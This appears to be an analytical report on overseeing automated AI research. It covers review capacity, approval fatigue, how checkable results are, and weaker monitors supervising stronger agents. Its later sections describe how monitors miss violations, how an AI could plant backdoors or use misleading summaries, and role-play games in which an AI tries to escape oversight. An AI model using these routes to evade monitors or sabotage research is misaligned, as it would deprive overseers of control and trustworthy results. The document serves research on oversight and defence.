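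The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company therefore dropped some reviews and made others less thorough. Delays also grew, with pull requests labelled as AI-written taking about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

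Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. This is evidence against the worry, because if human reviewers had been catching many serious bugs that the AI reviewers missed, cutting back their work should have led to more reverts. Anthropic's workforce study provides further evidence, since it found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in later deletions, bug-related removals or reversals.

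But reverts capture only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the label may favour safer changes. The merge rate is even less informative, because more lenient reviewers would also merge more. In AI research, a subtly wrong experiment may never crash anything, so nobody would have reason to revert it. The study is good evidence that a company can cut human review of ordinary software without a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about sabotage or false research results.

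Human review has declined less uniformly in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. AI-written ones were reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work is heavily automated, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already down at about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so habit explains part of the difference from other contributors.

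AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found longer delays but no extra rounds. If each review takes more time, counting pull requests understates the shortage of reviewers.

### How attention fails

Hiring more reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because people become worse at reviewing when nearly everything they see is fine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, but they still have to step in when the machine fails, and those cases are often the hardest.

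In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission and the requests are almost always harmless, users start to approve them without paying attention (approval fatigue). Careful checks also delay the work users are trying to finish. Users are more likely to agree with an agent's proposal if they see it before forming their own view. Over time, people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it.

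Careless approvals can affect later models. If a company trains on approval as a sign of success, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly, whether or not the work is sound.

The evidence on AI agents in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is still thin, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own experience. Users might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions over many steps that the user has to follow as they happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This is some sign of adaptation, but it doesn't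 show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

The supply of skilled reviewers is a longer-term problem. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, because agents now do much of the work that juniors used to learn from. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic can hire experienced people from elsewhere for now, but the whole industry can't do so indefinitely.

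*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to people can make a laboratory less safe because of approval fatigue. A reviewer who has already approved 300 routine actions may approve a harmful one without checking it carefully, while a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one properly. The following numbers are invented to show how the two effects combine.

| Cases sent to the reviewer each day | Chance that a harmful action is among them | Chance that the reviewer then catches it | Chance of catching it overall |
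|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 500 | 99% | 20% | 20% |

The best number in this example is 50. A real laboratory would have to measure both chances, and it is less likely to know the second.

### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. A laboratory can let agents act freely within set limits and require a person's approval only for actions such as deleting data or accessing a new system. It can also let an agent finish a unit of work and present all the changes together. Reviewers then have time to read what they approve, as they should with the 50 cases a week that reach people at Anthropic. But the laboratory then depends on whoever or whatever decides which cases matter. An agent could also do harm through a series of small steps, each within its limits, and a review of finished work would come too late to prevent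 them.

Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what looks important. In the earlier example, 800 careful reviews a week cover 40% of 2,000 changes. If output grows tenfold and the number of reviews stays the same, they cover 4%. The reviewers can still estimate how common mistakes are about as precisely, because precision depends mainly on how many changes they read and very little on the share they cover. Sampling lets people keep measuring quality without doing more work as output grows. But, as with transcripts, it is poor at catching rare acts. At 4% coverage, a single sabotaged change has a 96% chance of going unread.

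Summaries let people monitor everything, but only through what an AI model includes in them. To fit 424 hours of reading into ten, the model would have to shorten the text to about a fortieth of its length. Summaries can mislead even without deliberate deception. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the analysis agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were describing. The Singapore Consensus also mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation. A laboratory can have people check a random sample of summaries against the full records and count the important omissions, but this uses up some of the time the summaries saved.

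Reviewing plans instead of outputs puts human attention where it may have the most influence. A plan is short, and rejecting a bad one wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. But the agent may not follow an approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Research plans also change for good reasons, such as a surprising experimental result. If every change needs approval, reviewers again face too many requests, and if none does, people have approved something other than what the agent did. A monitor can compare the agent's actions with the plan and report major departures, but plan review then again relies on a monitor. Plan review also doesn't show that the results are correct.

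Whichever remedy a laboratory chooses, it can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the work they receive. If it plants 40 in a month and reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is about 75%, with a plausible range from 60% to 86%. The laboratory has to remove the missed errors before they reach working code. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, among other measures, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. Even so, a detection rate that falls as volume rises would be direct evidence of approval fatigue, which a count of approvals can't provide.

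## Deciding which results can be checked faster than they are produced

How much reviewers can check depends on the kind of result. An engineer can confirm in a minute that a program now runs twice as fast, but may need weeks to find out whether an experiment supports its conclusion. If most research were as easy to check as the program's speed, a laboratory could review its agents' results with modest effort, but researchers disagree about how much of it is.

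### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, probably including alignment research. If so, people could leave most of the production to AI and concentrate on evaluation.

Part of his evidence comes from computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, if a timetable involves 100 yes-or-no choices and 400 rules, checking a finished one takes 400 comparisons, but there are 2^100 possible timetables, or about 10^30. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that is quick for every problem of this type, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

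Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly tell whether it works.

For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

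Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Disagreement on 23% also means that each committee accepts about 11.5% of the papers that the other rejects, which is nearly half of everything it accepts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same line of experiments as evidence that peer review is a weak measure of quality. They add that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. Twelve hours of review therefore gives a rough judgement of a paper's merit but does not establish that the paper is correct.

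Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would face the same problem, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. Carlsmith's partial answer is that reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the work well, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. The same review can then justify less trust in an AI's work.

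### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that NP problems are defined as having solutions that are easy to check, so they are weak evidence that checking is easier than generating for other problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually finishes running. Writing one is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

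One critic replied below the post that people who delegate work can refuse to judge hard cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller one. A laboratory could likewise reject any code that its reviewers find hard to follow.

A reply defending the post pointed out that this fails against an adversary, who would look for work that seems clear but is wrong. It added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

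The critic agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but argued that delegation to AI can work with easier checks. If one AI claims to have found a security hole, people can usually verify the claim, for instance by watching an attack succeed. The critic also looked at results from a contest in hiding malicious behaviour inside innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

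Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding a flaw and ruling one out. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input and misbehaves on exactly one input. A reviewer who knows that input can confirm the flaw with a single run. Without it, the reviewer would need about 585 years to test all 2^64 inputs at a billion per second, and a trillion random tests would have about one chance in 18 million of finding it.

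Oversight involves both finding flaws and establishing that none remain. An AI that points out flaws can improve research a great deal even if people can't trust it when it finds nothing. But before a laboratory relies on a new model, it has to conclude that the model has no serious flaws, which is a claim about all cases. An unsuccessful search supports that claim only to the extent that the search would have found a flaw if there had been one.

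A mathematical proof can cover all cases at once, and a computer can check it quickly, but the proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. For a sorting program, programmers can specify that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a model honest or an experiment well designed.

Leike names two exceptions that matter for automated research. Deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, an AI could plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Code is also harder to evaluate when it is too dangerous to run. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

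### Three reasons why checking may lag

People who say that verification lags behind generation may mean that it takes more resources than generation, that it can't start until there is a result to check, or that it needs evidence that only becomes available with time. More computing power helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

| Why checking lags | Example | What more computing power can do |
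|---|---|---|
| It costs more | Testing a small change to a program on millions of inputs | Remove the lag, if a computer can do the check |
| It has to come afterwards | Checking a proof once it is complete | Shorten the delay, but rarely to nothing |
| It needs evidence from long use | Finding out how a model behaves after a year with the same users | Very little |

If a result takes one hour of computing to produce and ten to check, a laboratory with 11 times as much computing as the research needs can check every result and keep up. That is expensive, but the ratio stays the same as research grows. More computing does not help if the check depends on human judgement or if nobody knows how to do it.

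When a check has to follow the work, the laboratory can often split it into parts and run them at the same time. A thousand separate one-minute tests take nearly 17 hours on one machine but one minute on a thousand machines. Checking a long argument is harder to divide, because each step depends on the ones before it. A laboratory can also check parts of the work before the whole is finished, though some faults appear only when the parts are combined.

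Evidence from long use is the hardest to speed up. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a laboratory needs about 3,000 hours of use without a failure. It can run 3,000 copies for an hour each if a failure is as likely in the first hour as in the thousandth. But this test will miss a failure that occurs only after the system has built up 1,000 hours of memory. Simulated users can compress a year of conversations into a few days, but the simulated users may not change their habits as real users would.

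Faster research makes this problem worse. If a laboratory replaces its models every three months, it never has a year of evidence about one model before the next arrives. It can learn from older models, but only to the extent that the new model behaves like them.

### Sorting research by how people check it

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a clear quantitative measure shows whether a result is an improvement. People evaluate empirical work as they do in ordinary science, by judging experiments, interpreting the results and testing predictions. Conceptual work provides neither kind of feedback, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

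He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. Formal methods, the kind of checking used in mathematics and logic, offer the strongest checks, so mathematics shows how far checking can keep up under favourable conditions.

### Proofs: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Somebody first has to formalise the proof, which means translating both the statement and the argument into Lean. AI can now do much of this work.

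In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably not fatal, but the Lean check did not cover the argument that mathematicians were reading. The automated part of the check took seventeen hours, while people took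 weeks to discover what it applied to.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them in an evaluation where it attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results, or around 156 of the 372, had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the other 216 or so could contain errors.

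OpenAI had released ten results in August, all of them formalised, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Between the two releases, the number of results grew 37-fold, while the number of formalised results grew about 16-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose which results to include each time. Still, even in the field best suited to automated checking, the company published results faster than it formalised them.

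Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors may well be higher, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts closely in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors.

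Checking the rest by hand would take far longer than producing them. If an expert needs two working weeks, or 80 hours, for each of the 216 groups without a formalisation, checking them all would take 17,280 hours, compared with 648 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing to produce them. Even if all 4,000 attempts took three hours each and the total were divided among only the published groups, each group would have taken only about 32 hours. The 80-hour assumption may also be too low, since major results typically need months or years of expert review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

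Formalisation moves much of the checking to computers. A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet done so. Reading a statement is usually much quicker than reading its proof, so formalisation still saves people time.

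Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven notable, and only one had a Lean verification. Someone with Buzzard's expertise has to sort the results before a laboratory can decide where to spend the rest of its experts' time.

### Work scored by a number

Much of AI research aims to improve a score, such as how fast a program runs or how many questions a model answers correctly. A computer can calculate the score, often in minutes, so agents can try many ideas without waiting for a person.

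Anthropic tested agents on a task of this kind in its Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher experiment (2026). The agents had to find better ways to train a strong model using only guidance from a weaker one, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

**gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)**

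The best score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that scores 70% recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, and Anthropic's agents recovered 97%. On the illustrative scale above, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score quickly and accurately measured how well the method worked in the test, but Anthropic needed another experiment, on larger models, to find out whether it was useful elsewhere.

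Agents that try many ideas can also improve a score by luck. Suppose they test 1,000 ideas, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best idea will appear to add about 3.2 points, or 16% of the 20-point gap. Luck on this scale could not explain a rise from 23% to 97%, but it could easily produce a false improvement as large as those researchers often report. Measuring the winning idea again on fresh data removes this effect and takes only one more test.

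A laboratory should therefore ask how far the claim goes beyond the score. If agents make a program faster without changing its outputs in use, measuring its speed tests nearly the whole claim. For a training method, a score on small models is only a first check. Testing the method on a large model may take more computing than the agents needed to invent it, and the training may take days or weeks.

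### Empirical research

A score can't determine which hypothesis is worth testing or whether the evidence settles a question. Kirgis and colleagues studied this more open-ended work by giving agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data fed to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

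The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credits and separate credits for running experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except for a software fault that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but gave them up after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Every experiment behind such a conclusion can be free of bugs, so checking the code would reveal nothing wrong.

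AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews included several of the authors' main criticisms. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

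The AI reviewer rejected two bad papers written by AI, which is some evidence that AI can judge research better than it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues warn that they can't establish how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so a laboratory would also need to measure how often the reviewer rejects good papers.

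Finding out why the agents had failed took people much longer than reading the papers. The team spent more than 100 hours analysing the logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team. The two main runs lasted a combined 288 hours at most, so the analysis took at least a third as long as the research, even without counting the authors' reviews. By Leike's figures, the ratio for a conventional NeurIPS paper is about 1%. The comparison is loose because the team also had logs from other runs and was studying the agents in unusual depth. But if agents did the same work ten times as fast, 100 hours of analysis would be more than three times as long as the research.

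Two papers are a small sample, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. More capable models have appeared since and may write better papers, but those papers would not necessarily be easier to check, because any remaining flaws may be harder to see.

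Empirical claims can be tested as well as peer reviewed, because they imply predictions. If an agent concludes that no signal works, another agent can search for one that does, and a single success disproves the conclusion. Automated replication can therefore catch many false results. It is less useful when it repeats the original study's poor choice of data, or when the experiment is so large that the laboratory can run it only once.

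### Conceptual research

For some questions, researchers have to act on an answer before any experiment can test it. Carlsmith's examples include identifying how an AI system could become dangerous, setting an overall safety strategy, and building a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). People have a poor record of settling such questions. Experts in philosophy and politics, for instance, can disagree for generations.

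An argument may be unreliable even if every step looks convincing. Suppose a safety case has 20 steps, and reviewers have a 95% chance of being right about each one. If their errors are independent and the conclusion needs every step, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 36%. Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same errors, and there may be no experiment to correct them in time.

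Conceptual questions can become empirical. In 2018, researchers proposed having AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge difficult questions. Better models have since made such ideas easier to test. But that took years, and a laboratory about to train its next model may need an answer sooner.

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work might not be harder to automate than empirical work. AI systems already seem decent at philosophy to him, and the work doesn't have to wait for experiments. He is concerned about whether people could tell good conceptual work from bad. He proposes automating empirical safety research first, then using it to test methods of evaluating conceptual work. This plan works only if people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but he expects that developing safe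 systems far more capable than people will eventually require such advances.

A laboratory's judgement that its own oversight is good enough also depends partly on a conceptual argument. The laboratory can measure detection rates and delays, but someone has to argue that these measurements cover the dangers that matter.

### A procedure for sorting results

To decide which results it can check in time, a laboratory can follow these steps for each kind of work its agents do.

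1. Write down exactly what the result claims, and split it if necessary. "This method recovers 97% of the gap in our test" and "this method will improve our production models" need different checks.

2. Name the check for each claim, and what the check leaves out. A Lean proof leaves open whether the formal statement matches the original question, and a benchmark score leaves open whether the improvement carries over to other models. If the only available check is for people to think about the claim, record that too.

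3. Measure how long the check takes, from the finished result to a verdict, and divide by the time taken to produce the result. Record computing time, human time and unavoidable waiting separately, because more computing power may shorten only one of them.

4. Find out what will use the result before the verdict. The laboratory needs a record of which results depend on which, so that it can find everything affected by an error.

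The answers for the cases above differ widely.

| Kind of result | Available check | Time compared with producing | If work builds on it too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean, plus a person who compares the statements | About a fifth for the Navier–Stokes formalisation, but four weeks until a team reported the mismatch | One error can invalidate every proof that uses it, as with OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts |
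| Scored improvement | A new measurement on fresh data, then a test at full scale | Often much shorter for the measurement, possibly longer for the full-scale test | Later models may include a method that doesn't help them |
| Empirical study | Replication and expert review | At least a third as long for the log analysis by Kirgis and colleagues | Agents may abandon a good idea or pursue a bad one |
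| Conceptual argument | Expert criticism, and experiments if they become possible | No fixed end | A whole research programme may rest on a mistake |

A laboratory can also hold a result back until somebody has checked it. OpenAI says its model has solved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Withholding the proof keeps outsiders from building on any errors in it, but also from helping to find them.

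The share of results that a laboratory can check quickly is a poor guide to its total checking workload. For example, agents might produce 1,000 results a month: 700 scored improvements that each take a person six minutes to check, 250 empirical studies that each take eight hours, and 50 conceptual arguments that each take 40 hours. The scored improvements are 70% of the results but take only 70 hours to check. The other 30% take 4,000 hours, or 98% of the total, so speeding up the quick checks would save almost no time.

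If output grows tenfold and the mix stays the same, the slower checks will take 40,000 hours a month, far more than most review teams could supply. The laboratory might respond by favouring work it can score. Checking would then nearly keep pace with production, but questions without a score, including many about safety, would get less attention.

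## Testing whether weaker monitors can oversee stronger researchers

People can't do most of the slow checks by hand, so a lab needs AI overseers that can follow difficult research. In scalable oversight, a weaker overseer, often helped by AI, supervises a stronger system. Researchers have begun to measure how much worse this oversight gets as the capability gap between them grows.

### Choosing the overseer

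A laboratory can use an older model to monitor its newest agents. The laboratory has more experience with that model's faults, and a less capable model would be less able to carry out a deception of its own. But the older model may not be capable enough to follow the agents' work. A current model can follow it, but may share the agents' faults. If training has taught the agents to take some shortcut, a monitor with the same training may not flag it.

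Laboratories usually choose monitors for their ability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

AISI tested automated oversight in a security simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it read only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also read the agent's full reasoning. Giving a monitor more evidence can therefore make it miss many more violations, even when it is newer than the agent it monitors.

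AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. That could explain the result, but OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of transcripts nor a reason for the decline. A monitor from another company would have been a useful comparison. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

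METR accepted a similar restriction in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which tested different pairs of agents and monitors. METR measured how often each monitor failed to catch an agent completing a side task, with and without access to the agent's reasoning. A laboratory can run the same kind of test on its own candidate monitors, including an older model and one from another company.

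### Why more copies may add little

Running several copies of a monitor does less to make up for its weaknesses when the copies miss the same transcripts. Suppose each copy misses 20% of bad transcripts, and the laboratory investigates a transcript if any copy flags it. The next table compares two cases. In the first, the copies' errors are independent. In the second, every copy misses the same 15% of bad transcripts, and each also misses about 6% of the rest at random, so each still misses about 20% in total.

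| Copies | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if 15% fool every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 15.0% |

Copies of one model can give different answers because they generate text with some randomness. Another copy may therefore correct a careless slip, but it won't correct a misunderstanding that every copy shares. For the laboratory in the right-hand column, copies beyond the second add almost nothing except false alarms.

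A lab can measure how much two monitors' errors overlap by giving both the same 1,000 transcripts that it knows are bad. If each monitor misses 200 and their errors are independent, about 40 transcripts should get past both. If 160 get past both, the second monitor catches only 40 of the 200 that the first missed.

A weaker monitor could be a better addition to the first if it tends to miss different transcripts. Suppose it misses 300 of the 1,000 transcripts, but its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Together they would miss only about 60. A laboratory that ranked monitors by their individual detection rates would reject the weaker monitor.

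### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the capability gap affects oversight by having language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets two Elo ratings for each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent.

Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result:

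**overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))**

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%, and one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also measured general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If two models' ratings differ by 400 points, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The overseer's chance of success can't be calculated from this gap alone, because general ability may help one role more than the other.

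To connect the two kinds of rating, they use a line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and further ability doesn't help. Between the plateaus:

**game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general rating − minimum general rating needed)**

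If the slope is 0.5 for both roles and neither has an advantage at equal ability, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 200-point gap in the game. The overseer then wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can win whatever the opponent adds. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings broadly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once the models found the best strategy. Checking work in a laboratory may plateau in a similar way. A cheap monitor may be as good as an expensive one at spotting a deleted file, and both may fail to follow a new mathematical argument.

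The main study used four games that resemble oversight more closely. The success rates are estimates for an overseer that uses the best number of oversight steps against a system 400 general points above it.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The judge, while the debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
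| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both sides, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor, while the AI stays about the same | 9.4% |

In **Debate**, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a weaker model judges from the transcript. The 51.7% is much higher than the other results only because a judge would get 50% by guessing, so the debate gave the judge almost no usable help at this gap. Judges with more general ability did better on three of the four question sets, and performance on the fourth was mostly flat.

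In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a player who secretly eliminates one of them each night. They discuss their suspicions by day and vote on whom to remove. More capable models improved more at detecting the deception than at carrying it out.

In Backdoor Code, the attacker has to change a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input. More capable attackers were better at making changes that worked, but their working changes were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10.0% for overseers seems to depend on extending the trend to stronger systems than those tested.

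**Wargames** takes place at a fictional AI company over five simulated months. Every month, the AI and its monitor each choose five actions, and another model narrates what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. The monitor's low success rate suggests that the game favoured the AI from the start, although Engels and colleagues told the narrator to be strict.

The practical lesson is to choose tasks that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. A laboratory could, for example, require an agent to provide a result that a monitor can reproduce, instead of asking the monitor to judge the agent's explanation.

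### Small steps or large ones

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Smaller capability gaps make each round easier but require more rounds, and a failure in any round removes the basis for trusting later overseers.

This example applies Engels and colleagues' formula to invented numbers. The final system is 800 general points above the first overseer, each general point adds one point in the game, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage against a system of equal ability.

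| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Four steps work best. With 16, the overseer has a good chance at each step but has to succeed at all of them. Even the smallest step has at most a 91% chance of success, because that is the overseer's chance against a system of equal ability.

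Without the overseer's advantage, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and four steps 0.3%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best if neither side has an advantage at equal ability and both gain equally from general ability. They estimate that in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, more steps help as the ability gap grows. In Backdoor Code, they estimate that two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is best again beyond that range because the attacker improves faster than the overseer.

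They also consider what happens if a laboratory has to repeat the whole process and any failure means a permanent loss of control. If each round succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all have succeeded falls below half after seven rounds. Seven rounds take three and a half years at one every six months, but seven months at one a month. Faster development is more dangerous per year unless each round also becomes safer.

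### What the games leave out

A laboratory can't use the success rates to estimate how often its monitors would catch sabotage. Each game ends with a winner, but a false research result may go undiscovered. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, but real ones can span several files. Real debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge.

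Engels and colleagues also played out only single steps of oversight and calculated the nested results from them, treating the steps as independent. In a laboratory, an overseer that had learned a mistaken rule could pass it on, making later steps more likely to fail together. But a laboratory's overseer can rerun code, search old records and use more computing power than the agent did. The games give little evidence about how much these advantages would help.

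Experiments with human overseers give another reason for caution. For one study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually right but not always. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

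Recchia and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both people and models working alone. They found that part of the success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. This advantage will shrink as models learn more. A weaker overseer therefore needs an advantage that lasts, such as access to evidence the agent can't change.

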